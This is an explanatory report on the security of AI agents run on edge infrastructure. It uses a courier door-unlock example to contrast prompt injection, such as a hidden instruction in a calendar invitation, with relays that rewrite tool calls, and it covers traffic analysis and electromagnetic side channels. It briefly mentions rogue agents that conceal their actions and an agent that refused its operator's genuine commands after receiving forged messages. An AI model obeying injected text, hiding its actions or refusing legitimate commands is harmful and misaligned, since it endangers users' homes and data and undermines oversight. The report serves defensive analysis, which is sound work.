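# Security of AI agent services run on edge infrastructure: threats beyond the model

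## How an edge agent service works and who handles a request

An AI agent service uses software to carry out requests made in ordinary language, such as moving a meeting, sorting a mailbox or opening a door. Most of this software runs in large data centres, but in 2025 and 2026 companies began to run more of it at the edge of the network, on machines nearer the user. These include phones, home hubs, and computers in mobile operators' buildings and at content-delivery network sites. Much research on agent security examines whether hostile text can make the language model produce a harmful output. But even when the model's output is correct, a request passes through computers, radio links and relays that belong to several parties, some of which can read, change or stop the request.

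### Models, agents and edge nodes

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own it cannot read a calendar or move a bolt. An agent is a second program that connects the model to tools. It sends the model the user's request with a list of available tools, and the model may return a tool call, a structured instruction such as "read the calendar from 14:00 to 16:00". The agent executes the call, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer. *Toward Edge General Intelligence with Agentic AI and Agentification* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as a perception-reasoning-action loop that can run on the device, at the edge or in the cloud.

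An edge node is a computer near the user that runs part or all of the service. The host operator, who controls the node's hardware and system software, is often neither the user nor the agent's maker.

The loop makes agents more sensitive than chatbots to slow model providers. A chatbot might call a model once per question, while an agent might chain ten calls, so a provider that is 50 milliseconds slower per call adds 500 milliseconds to the agent's task (Cloudflare, 2026). The client also resends all the earlier prompts, tools and context with every new request in a session (Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, *Powering the agents*).

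### Why services move to the edge

Xie, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Wireless Security*, give the usual reasons: less delay, less bandwidth and data that stays local.

Delay matters most in speech. NVIDIA, which sells the processors for these sites, says a conversation feels laggy when the delay exceeds about 500 milliseconds. Part of the delay comes from the network round trip and the wait for a free processor, and both depend largely on where the model runs. The cable company Comcast tested one small voice model on four processors, first in a central cluster and then spread over four sites. The spread-out version stayed within the 500-millisecond limit during bursts of calls, and each token cost 52.8% less than in the central cluster at normal load and 76.1% less in a burst. These are NVIDIA's own figures for a workload that suits its product, and the company warns that results will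 vary in production.

The bandwidth argument for local processing applies to video. For 1,000 high-resolution cameras, NVIDIA estimates that local processing could cut the steady load on the main network from tens of gigabits per second to a few. A typed request to open a door uses far less data than video.

Calling data "local" can mean that it stays in the user's house, or only that it stays in the same city or legal jurisdiction, possibly on a server owned by someone the user doesn't know.

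### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Telecom companies have announced the largest plans. Atri, in *NVIDIA, Telecom Leaders Build AI Grids to Optimize Inference on Distributed Networks*, lists six operators, including Spectrum, whose network has more than 1,000 edge data centres within 10 milliseconds of 500 million devices. Spectrum's initial use is rendering graphics, not running agents. AT&T and Cisco have a system working in a Dallas district and a commercial pilot at an industrial services firm, according to Fierce Network's *AT&T, Cisco put AI Grid to work at the network edge*. Le Maistre (2026), in *Nvidia boasts greater AI-RAN and AI factory traction with telcos*, counts the European operators Deutsche Telekom, Elisa, Orange and BT among those making progress with AI computing inside the radio network, but Blackman (2026), in *Telcos doing telco things*, called the business case "hazy".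 It is still unclear how much agent traffic will end up at base stations.

Content-delivery networks, which keep copies of websites in many cities so that pages load quickly, are further along. Akamai (2026) routes AI work among core sites, regional sites and 4,400 edge locations. Cloudflare's *The AI Inference platform* advertises more than 50 models in over 200 cities. Cloudflare also passes requests on to models that other companies run, so it can be the host operator for one request and a relay for the next.

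Home Assistant, an open-source smart home system, can use a model on the user's own hardware or in the cloud (*Building the AI-powered local smart home*, 2025). It connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to models, and can reach about 400 more models through a relay called OpenRouter. SwitchBot sells a hub that runs automations locally and includes an agent that uses the household's cameras and devices.

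On Android phones, AppFunctions, introduced in February 2026, lets an agent call functions inside other apps without going through a server (Android Developers Blog, 2026). In May, developers could preview Gemini Nano 4, a model that runs on the phone (Android Developers Blog, 2026).

### A courier at three o'clock

Suppose a user at work tells their phone to let a courier in at three o'clock. The agent runs on an edge server that a third party owns, perhaps a company that rents space beside a mobile base station. The agent reads the user's calendar, finds the delivery and calls a tool that unlocks the front door.

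The user owns the phone, but its maker and the app's developer control most of its software. The phone turns the user's speech into text and sends the text with a login token, a string that proves which account the request comes from. The speech, text and token are all readable on the phone.

The radio link and the network behind it belong to the mobile operator. The app has already encrypted the request, so the operator cannot read it. The operator can still see which subscriber is sending data, to what address, how much and when.

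The phone's encryption ends at the edge node, so the server's memory holds the user's sentence, the login token, the calendar entry, and the credentials for the calendar and the lock in readable form. The server also holds the pending task until three o'clock, so it has to be running and connected then too.

If the edge node cannot run a capable enough model, the agent sends its prompt elsewhere, often through a relay. The relay ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the next server, so it holds both the prompt and the reply in readable form. Cloudflare's gateway, for example, uses this access to switch to another provider when one fails and to store replies as they arrive, so that an interrupted agent can collect them later.

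The model belongs to whoever serves it, which here is a cloud provider. The courier task needs about three calls to the model. The first returns a tool call to read the calendar. The second includes the calendar entry in the prompt and returns a tool call to unlock the door at three. The third turns the result into a reply for the user. Because each call repeats the earlier text, the relay and the provider receive the user's sentence three times and the calendar entry twice. The provider may also keep the intermediate values it computed from that text (the KV cache) to save work on the next call. Chen and colleagues describe this as routine on Cloudflare's service.

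At three o'clock the agent sends the unlock command to the home's message bus. The bus, also called a broker, is a program that receives messages on named channels and passes them to the devices and programs that subscribe. MQTT is a common protocol for this. The broker runs on the user's hub and can read which door should open and which agent supposedly sent the command.

The hub translates the command for the lock, and the lock turns. This step requires no information about couriers or calendars. A log on the hub, on the edge node or in a manufacturer's cloud then records the event, so whoever keeps the log can see when people enter the home.

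*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed this last stretch 150 times in a working smart home. The average time from the agent's message to the confirmed change in the device was 117 milliseconds. Reaching the broker took 36 of those milliseconds, and the hub's own checks and commands took the rest. The paper estimates that a door lock needs about 500 milliseconds to turn, which would give an automatic monitor a moment to step in, but the device it timed was a light and it did not measure the lock.

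### What transport encryption protects

Security engineers ask whether a system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only the intended parties can read the data. It fails if a burglar learns that the user is out and the door will open at three. Integrity means that data arrives unaltered and from the stated sender. It fails if "three" changes to "two" on the way, or if the lock acts on a command that no agent issued. Availability means that the service works when someone needs it. It fails if the door doesn't open when the courier arrives.

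Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol used by secure websites, usually protects data in transit. When the phone connects, the edge server presents a certificate signed by an authority the phone trusts and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides agree on secret keys, encrypt everything they send and attach a check value that reveals tampering. Someone on the link who lacks these keys cannot read the request or change it unnoticed, but can still see addresses, message sizes and timing, and can cut or flood the link. Xie and colleagues add that some services might weaken their encryption to save time, but they give no examples.

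TLS protects data only between the two machines at either end of a connection. The courier request travels over separate connections from phone to edge node, from edge node to relay, and from relay to model provider, so the edge node and the relay each hold the text unencrypted in memory. An edge node could change the request and send the new version onward over a valid TLS connection. The certificate establishes the server's name but not what software the server runs. Engineers try to narrow this gap with remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what software is running.

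An encrypted link also does not prove who wrote a message. Zhan and colleagues ran their message bus inside an encrypted private network, but the broker still accepted commands with a false sender name.

### All in the cloud, all local, or mixed

Zhan and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, and the courier request would meet different parties in each.

When everything is in the cloud, the agent and the model run in a data centre, and the agent controls the lock through an online service. The provider has one place to enforce rules and keep logs, but the request, the calendar entry and the command all travel outside the home.

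In a fully local setup, the agent and the model run on the user's own hub or phone. No outside company needs to read the request, even if the user sends it from work over an encrypted connection to the house. However, the hardware is weaker, and the user must secure several household devices without a central checkpoint.

A mixed arrangement, as in the courier example, handles quick actions nearby and sends heavier reasoning to the cloud. It has the weaknesses of both approaches unless its designers divide the work carefully.

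In practice, it can be hard to tell which arrangement a system uses. Zhan and colleagues saw no data leave their private network during 280 local operations over ten minutes, while ten calls to a cloud model sent 64,981 bytes to outside addresses. They caution that the two workloads did not match. They also describe the agents in this "edge-local" home as using commercial models over the internet. The finding that no data left the network therefore covers only sensor readings and device commands, and the home as a whole better fits their definition of a mixed system.

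Apple (2026) states that its assistant's models run on the device and on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute, where neither Apple nor anyone else can access personal data. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* describes a further tier, Google Cloud, for the heaviest requests. The software developer Simon Willison reports instead that Private Cloud Compute runs some models in Google Cloud, on NVIDIA hardware. On either account, some requests run on machines that Apple does not own, so the privacy promise must depend on technical safeguards and contracts.

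### Where an attacker can stand

Zhan and colleagues consider three kinds of attacker: one with remote access, one with physical access, and a rogue agent. An attacker could also hold any of four other positions along the path of the courier request.

| Position | In the courier example | What the position allows |
|---|---|---|
| On-path observer | Someone recording packets on the radio link or an internet provider's network | Sees addresses, sizes and timing, but cannot decrypt the content |
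| Intermediary | The company that runs the relay between agent and model | Reads prompts and replies, and can alter a tool call before the agent executes it |
| Host operator | The edge server's owner, or an administrator on its staff | Reads memory and storage, changes the software, switches the machine off |
| Another tenant | A different customer with software on the same server | Competes for capacity, and may pick up traces of the agent's activity |
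| Thief with physical access | Someone who steals the phone or hub, or opens the server's cabinet | Copies stored data and credentials, or connects equipment |
| Rogue agent | A compromised program already connected to the home's message bus | Sends commands under another agent's name |
| Remote intruder | Someone elsewhere with a stolen password or a route to an exposed service | Does whatever that account or service permits |

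A tenant can cause trouble without being hostile. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that customers of pay-per-use services compete with other people's traffic and have no strict guarantee that a request will go through.

One party can also hold several positions. A mobile operator that owns the edge server is both an on-path observer and the host operator, and a remote intruder who obtains administrator rights can see what the host operator sees. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* that multi-LLM systems at the edge should trust no component by default and should check every data request, tool call and message between models. Those checks need computing power, and a home hub or phone has little to spare.

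## How infrastructure risks differ from risks to the model

A risk is at the infrastructure level if harm could still occur when the model returns exactly the tool call that the user's request required. If the correct call would prevent the harm, the risk is at the model level. In the courier example, the correct call unlocks the front door at three o'clock. The service has an infrastructure risk if, despite that call, the door could open at two or stay shut, or a stranger could learn the time.

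The test works because the model and the agent are separate programs. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that training shapes what a model generates, but the agent executes whatever it receives. The agents they examined run a command without checking that it came from the model.

*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that return the right result but also do something forbidden, such as removing personal details from a document while sending the original elsewhere. Agents had to choose among three similar tools, one of which was a counterfeit of this kind. With the tools listed in random order, agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of the 60 trials that listed it first and in none of the others. Every trial produced a correct result, judged by the tool call rather than the whole task, so a check of results alone would have found nothing.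 Such cases fall between model and infrastructure risks, because the model chose the tool but someone else wrote the harmful code.

### Two ways to open the door to a stranger

One way for a burglar to get the door open at two is to mislead the model by prompt injection, which works because the model cannot reliably tell whether text is an instruction from the user or just material to read. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker's text goes straight to the model, from indirect injection, where the text is in a web page, email or document that the agent later retrieves.

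The burglar could send the user a calendar invitation with an instruction hidden in its description. The agent reads the calendar, as the task requires, and adds the description to the prompt. The model processes that text the same way as the user's words and is likely to follow instructions regardless of their source (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026)). If it follows this one, it returns a tool call to open the door at two o'clock. The relay, hub and lock all work properly, and the door opens for the burglar.

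The other way is to use the relay. This time the calendar is harmless and the model correctly returns a call for three o'clock, but the relay changes "three" to "two" before forwarding it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the agent cannot tell whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute. The relay can also leave the model's accompanying message unchanged, so the user reads that the door will open at three.

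An attacker can inject a prompt without controlling any machine in the service. *IterInject* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls one outside source and cannot see the user's request or the model's internals. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes attackers who alter a document and wait for an agent to read it. Changing the tool call is harder because the attacker must run the relay or break into it, but one dishonest relay can reach all its customers. Dishonest relays exist. Luo and colleagues cite a survey of 428 routers that found nine inserting code into responses.

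Luo and colleagues tested prompt injection and relay attacks on the same five models, using a set of agent tasks called Agent Security Bench. Instructions in the user's message redirected the agent in 42.6% of cases. Instructions in retrieved material did so in 28.1%, with a range of 8.1% to 46.2% across models, so the choice of model matters. Attacks in which a relay rewrote the model's response succeeded in 89.1% of cases. The researchers warn that these figures are not directly comparable, because an injection works only if the model follows it, while a relay acts after the model has finished. The gap shows that model safeguards don't protect against a relay, but it doesn't show that relay attacks are the greater danger overall.

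Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, found that switching a coding agent among four models gave no protection against commands inserted by a router. Having a separate model review each command stopped between 39% and 64% of the harmful ones, but also blocked some legitimate actions. A filter can flag a command that looks dangerous, but if a router changes "unlock at three" to "unlock at two", the new command looks as ordinary as the original.

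Prompt injection and relay tampering leave different evidence. After a prompt injection, the hidden instruction may still be in the calendar, and a full log of the conversation would show the model reading it and then returning the wrong tool call. After relay tampering, the agent's log shows only the altered call, so an investigator would need the provider's record of the original to find the difference. The agent's next request normally repeats the earlier conversation, so the provider might receive the altered call too, but the relay could change it back before forwarding the request.

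The model's maker can train it to resist injected instructions, and the agent's developer can restrict what outside text is able to trigger, but neither measure stops a relay from altering tool calls. The user can stop using the relay, or the provider can sign each tool call so that software running beside the agent can detect a change before the call runs. Luo and colleagues built such a system, which rejected every tampered response in their tests.

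Both attacks could be stopped by a rule that the hub opens the door only during a period the user has approved directly. A call for two o'clock would then fail whether it came from the model or the relay. The rule has to be enforced where the relay can't change or bypass it. Fu and colleagues found that one coding agent's read-only "plan" mode existed only as an instruction in the prompt, so the agent still executed commands that the router inserted.

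### Where the two kinds meet

The test is ambiguous when one kind of fault causes the other. For example, a relay could change the user's request from "three" to "two" before it reaches the model and leave the response unaltered. The model's call would then match the request it received but not the one the user sent. Luo and colleagues also tested altered requests, which redirected the agent in 98.9% of cases on Agent Security Bench. On a set of programming problems, however, altered requests never produced the intended security flaw, while altered responses produced it in 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests. An altered request still has to go through the model, which may explain the difference.

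A misled model can also expose the infrastructure. The edge node holds the credentials for the lock. If the agent's software lets the model read them, a hidden instruction could make the model put them in an email. The burglar could then command the lock directly, so better behaviour by the model would no longer help.

Tampering can also affect what an agent trusts. In the home system that Zhan and colleagues studied, an agent that had received forged messages began refusing its operator's genuine commands on the same channel.

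### The claim that architecture matters most

Zhan and colleagues argue that "deployment architecture determines security posture more than any model-level or prompt-level mitigation". They use "architecture" to mean where the agent runs, how it connects to devices and how its logs travel.

The evidence comes from a home automation system in daily use. It had three machines, each with its own agent. A Mac mini coordinated the others and hosted the message broker, an Android phone served as a mobile node, and a small Intel computer passed commands to Home Assistant. The Mac mini's agent used Claude Opus 4.6, the phone's used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Intel computer's used GPT-5.2. The listed home devices were five lights, three switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone, but no door lock. Two more machines joined after the main measurements.

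A model's guardrails don't determine where an agent sends data or how quickly its commands are logged. In one study's comparison, a cloud agent with excellent guardrails still sends about 65 kilobytes of context to outside servers in each planning cycle. A local agent with no guardrails sends nothing outside, and its commands reach the log quickly enough for a monitor to stop a slow device.

This contrast is weaker than it looks because the 65 kilobytes come from the ten cloud calls whose workload did not match the local one, and the "local" agents also sent prompts to outside models. The contrast also covers only where data goes and how fast a monitor can detect a command, not how easily a stranger's calendar invitation could mislead either agent. The unguarded local agent might well do worse on that, especially since Zhan and colleagues say that edge hardware cannot run a full set of guardrails.

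A more basic problem is that the study excludes prompt injection and other attacks on the model, on the grounds that they are independent of architecture. It therefore cannot show which kind of risk is larger. *IterInject* studies prompt injection but excludes compromises of the infrastructure. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents need defences at both levels and that "neither alone is sufficient", which fits poorly with their ranking.

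The evidence supports the narrower claim that architecture determines which parties can read, change or stop a request, and that training the model does not remove that access. Evidence from one small home cannot show that architecture matters more than the model's behaviour, or how often either kind of failure happens elsewhere.

### The case that misled models matter more

In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, released its third list of the main risks to applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, as they had in both earlier editions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. However, prompt injection would not have reached the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clear cases reach public databases because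 security teams work hard to stop it.

That explanation is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it. Prompt injection's first place rests mainly on expert judgement. Cyber Security News reports that the ranking gave about 75% of the weight to practitioners' votes and 25% to a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify.

Other entries support the case more firmly. Misinformation, false output credible enough to influence a person or an agent's action, is among the leading risks by number of incidents and needs no attacker. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than the task needs, so that a bad output does real damage. It rose from sixth place to third. In the OWASP (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree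 most clearly.

Attacks from 2025 support the same conclusion. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which attackers who adapted their injections to the defences got past them at least half the time.

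Prompt injection is probably the more common attack, since sending an email is easier than taking over a relay. But incident counts can't confirm this, because victims may never notice that a relay changed a command. OWASP's main advice to designers is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to limit what the model can reach. This also gives some support to Zhan and colleagues, because limiting the model's reach is a decision about architecture.

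### How threat catalogues place infrastructure

Engineers often look for threats with STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Infrastructure risks fit these categories easily. A program that sends the unlock command under the agent's name is spoofing, and a relay that changes the hour is tampering. Repudiation applies if no reliable record shows who ordered the door to be opened. Prompt injection is harder to classify. It resembles elevation of privilege because a stranger's text gains the user's authority, but the stranger doesn't have to break an access rule.

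Research reviews divide the subject differently. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) draws on 198 works and sorts threats by confidentiality, integrity and availability. It treats shared infrastructure as a design choice that can affect a system's security. Ferrag and colleagues group attacks on system privacy separately from flaws in the protocols that connect agents and tools.

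*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) assigns 116 papers to seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance. Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another, which is consistent with how model safeguards fail against a dishonest relay. Research focuses on prompt injection and attacks on the model. The seven layers do not include the network link or the host machine, and the survey excludes the physical security of hardware.

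OWASP's separate list for agents, from December 2025, includes both kinds of risk. The table below applies the correct-output test to its ten entries. The descriptions are based on Sotiropoulos and colleagues and on TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*.

| OWASP entry | What it covers | Could it happen with a correct tool call? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Hostile content changes the agent's aim | No |
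| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Usually not |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent leaks or exceeds its access rights | Yes, once an attacker holds the credentials |
| Supply chain | A compromised tool or component changes behaviour or exposes data | Yes |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code | Usually not |
| Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later behaviour | Usually not |
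| Insecure communication between agents | Unprotected messages allow spoofing | Yes |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | Yes, if the signal comes from a device or link |
| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve harm | Yes, if a relay rewrites the explanation |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or pursues its own course | Usually not |

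No entry in this list specifically covers an edge server's owner reading its memory, an observer inferring information from encrypted traffic, or someone jamming a radio link. A developer who used only the list could protect the courier service against hidden instructions and forged messages without considering who owns the server beside the base station.

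## What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted traffic

An on-path observer of the courier request sees only a list of encrypted packets, each with a time, a size and a direction. Drawing conclusions from such a list is called traffic analysis. Since 2024, researchers have used it to recover parts of a language model's replies and to identify the topic of a question, the model that answered and the agent in use. A relay doesn't need traffic analysis because it can already read the text.

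### Why encryption leaves sizes visible

Most modern TLS connections combine each byte of a message with a byte of a secret key stream, so a longer message produces a longer encrypted one. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Some ciphers work in blocks of 16 bytes and round the size up, which blurs it slightly. This is not a flaw in the encryption, which still keeps the words secret. A sender who wants to hide the length has to add filler before encrypting.

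Encryption cannot hide timing or direction either, because the network has to carry each packet somewhere at some moment.

Most chat services send each token as soon as the model produces it so that the user can start reading, which lets an observer measure the tokens one by one. If a service sent each reply in one piece, the observer would learn roughly how long the reply was.

Suppose the agent replies, "The door will open at three." If each word is one token, including the space before it, and every message carries 100 bytes of fixed overhead, the observer records these sizes:

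| Token | The | door | will | open | at | three | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with leading space | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Bytes on the link | 103 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 103 | 106 | 101 |

If the reply said "two", the sixth message would have 104 bytes. An observer who knew the agent's usual wording could therefore tell two o'clock from three o'clock, but not three from seven or eight. If a service resends the whole reply so far with each new token, as some do, the observer subtracts each message's size from that of the next.

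### From lengths back to words

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) turned such sequences back into text. Lengths alone leave too many possibilities, since even a sentence missing only a four-letter and a five-letter noun has at least 795,600 grammatical completions. So they trained language models to translate lengths into English, using GPT-4's replies as examples. One model guessed the first sentence, and another guessed each later sentence from its lengths and the previous guess. This works because assistants reuse phrases, especially at the start of a reply.

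In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 replies, the attack identified the topic of the first sentence in 54.5% of cases and came very close to its meaning in 28.9%. For whole replies, the figures fell to 38.0% and 5.5%. The paper's summary reports the higher figures as results for "responses", although they cover only first sentences.

The test for finding the topic was also lenient. For example, the attack's guess of "sleep patterns" counted as a success for a reply saying that alcohol can harm liver function. With real network traffic, where some services bundled tokens together, the success rate for first sentences ranged from 17.7% to 53.0%. It was about 5% when the researchers trained their model on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies.

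### Guessing the topic

McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tried the easier task of telling whether a chat was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, keeping 20 versions for testing.

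The paper's score combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of target chats that set off an alarm), and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives the threshold as 98%, but four of the 17 are slightly below that in its results.) Models from Google and Amazon leaked less, with scores between 71% and 84%. For most models, packet sizes alone were enough.

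Almost half of the chats in this experiment were about money laundering. On a real network such chats are rare, so even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 chat in 10,000 is sensitive, and a detector catches 90% of the sensitive chats but also flags 1% of the others. In a million chats, 100 are sensitive. The detector flags 90 of these and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are right. If it instead flags 0.01% of harmless chats, it raises about 100 false alarms, and about 47% of its alarms are right.

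McDonald and Bar Or project that, at this same ratio, a detector would find 20% of the target chats without a single false alarm for 17 models. It would find half of the chats for only eight of those models, still with no false alarms. They advise caution because they extrapolated these figures from a much smaller test.

The data is too limited to support a false alarm rate of zero. The researchers had at most 11,716 harmless questions per model. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.026%, at 95% confidence. With that rate and 20% recall, only about 7% of alarms would be correct. An observer could raise that share by waiting for several suspicious chats from the same person.

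### What tool calls add

Agents reveal more to an observer because they alternate between calling the model and using tools. On the link from the edge node to the model provider, the courier request might begin with an outgoing burst of data containing the prompt. After a pause, a short burst comes back with the tool call. The link goes quiet while the agent reads the calendar, and then a larger burst goes out, with the calendar entry added to the earlier text. *ANT* (2026), a dataset for studying such traffic, matches an agent's model calls and tool events with the network flows at the same moment.

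Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested how recognisable these patterns are. Their system, AgentPrint, counts the packets and bytes in short time slices and passes the counts to a neural network. A web search produced one burst for finding pages and another for summarising them. Image generation began with a text description, then a wait, then a large burst. Plain conversation produced a fairly even flow.

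AgentPrint picked the right agent out of 50 in 86.7% of cases, with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 0.866. It recognised five types of behaviour, such as searching or writing code, with 94.1% accuracy. When the traffic also included agents not in its training data, the median F1 score stayed above 0.80.

The researchers designed their prompts to make each agent use its main function. They point out that an email-writing agent might answer a casual health question without using any tools, which would leave an eavesdropper little to recognise. Scores would probably be lower in everyday use.

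Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they use. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and allowed three guesses, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Their method succeeded for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% across all 923 occupations in their database. It also succeeded for 69.1% of 49 real participants, based on which agents they preferred to use. The agents someone uses over several weeks can therefore reveal their occupation, even though no single request contains it.

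### The September 2026 benchmark

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of inference under the same conditions. They sent each of 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times, for 60,000 interactions. They also recorded teams of two to five agents working on shared tasks. They then checked whether a classifier could identify the model, the type of prompt or the team's task from packet sizes, timing and direction.

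| What the classifier identified | Number of options | Random guessing | Headline accuracy | Accuracy in the detailed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Prompt category, such as coding or summarising | 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Task of a team of agents | 10 | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

The number of team runs also varies within the paper, from 2,838 in the summary to 3,970 in the description of the dataset.

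The strongest clue to the model was the pattern of bursts, meaning runs of packets in the same direction. Burst measurements alone identified the model with 94.2% accuracy. For teams of agents, the classifier identified the task from one member's traffic in 66.5% or 78.0% of cases, depending on how the team was organised. Without any information about packet and burst sizes, it still identified the task in 54.0% or 58.7% of cases.

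An observer on a real network would face a harder problem. The classifier always chose from a fixed list of models, prompt types or tasks, and had labelled examples of each, along with the start and end points of every interaction. Although the title refers to cloud services, the researchers ran the models on their own server. All the agent teams used the same small model, and their traffic never left the machine, so no internet delays disturbed the timing. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on one way of organising a team and tested it on the other.

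### What changes at the edge

Moving an agent closer to the user also exposes its traffic to people nearby. Anyone in radio range of a phone or home hub can record its transmissions without access to an operator's equipment. Wi-Fi and mobile networks add their own encryption, but much of the size and timing information remains visible.

Users of an edge node also have fewer people to hide among. A large data centre might serve millions of people, while a node might serve one building. If that building is a clinic, perhaps 1 chat in 20 is sensitive instead of 1 in 10,000. With the earlier detector, which has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, about 83% of alarms would then be correct instead of 0.9%. In a private home, the observer already knows whose traffic it is. A short message to a hub that is usually quiet in the afternoon might suggest that someone has used the door.

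Running the model locally removes some of this evidence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which looked for unapproved agents on company computers, notes that network monitoring cannot detect local models. If the agent and the model both run on the user's hub, an outside observer sees only the tool calls that leave the home.

### Signals from the machine itself

A computer also gives off electromagnetic signals while it works, even if it sends nothing over a network. *ClawGuard* (2026) explains this with an approximate formula for a chip's power use:

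P ≈ α × C × V² × f

Here α measures how much of the circuitry is switching, C is the capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Different computations change α and therefore the current, and an antenna can pick up a noisy trace of those changes. *ClawGuard* uses these emissions defensively, to detect when someone has hijacked an agent.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, recovered words from a small language model running on a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer. They recorded the processor's emissions as the model scored every possible next token. The model was repeating one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" or "depression". After training on about 1,700 recordings per word, their classifier identified the word in 97.2% of new recordings. They also used the emissions to estimate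 the model's internal state and reconstruct the prompt, which recovered the key word in 88.7% of 1,024 tests.

Several conditions made this easier than a real attack. Every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one other word. The probe sat under the circuit board at the processor, the researchers fixed the processor's speed, and a signal from their software marked the relevant part of each recording. For words outside the training set, the best version had the correct word among its first 100 guesses in 67% of cases, but never among its first five. Someone who can open the server's cabinet might be able to use this method, but the experiment gives no evidence that someone listening from the street could.

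In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured a powerful graphics processor from further away. They detected traces of a language model's computation with an antenna 100 centimetres from the chip, behind glass. Each new token appeared in their recordings as a separate stretch of activity, so an observer could count the tokens in a reply even if it never crossed a network. They mainly wanted to steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but they conclude that this is not yet practical from a distance.

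Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance. It helps less against someone who can reach the chip. For that case, Alhalawani and colleagues suggest doing the calculations in a random order or disguising the intermediate values, but they tested neither.

### Padding, batching and dummy traffic

A provider can protect its network traffic by adding random filler to each message (padding), sending several tokens together (batching) or mixing in fake packets (dummy traffic). McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. They padded live traffic and simulated the other two on recorded traffic.

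| Defence | Classifier's score, before and after | Cost | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% to 92.9% | More data to send | Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in jumps | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba batch tokens, probably for other reasons |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | None reported |

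Other models benefited more. Dummy packets reduced the score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% when the classifier used packet sizes. Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most models in the simulation. However, Alibaba's models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and they were still among the 17 with no false alarms in the projection.

Cloudflare introduced padding after the work by Weiss and colleagues. After the warning from McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and xAI made changes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. The measurements for the 28 models all predate these fixes.

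McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably weakens their attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk, at least with current techniques. Their judgement is plausible for large services, even with a drop of less than five points, because when the topic is rare, a slight increase in the false alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. It is less reassuring for the clinic, where sensitive chats are common.

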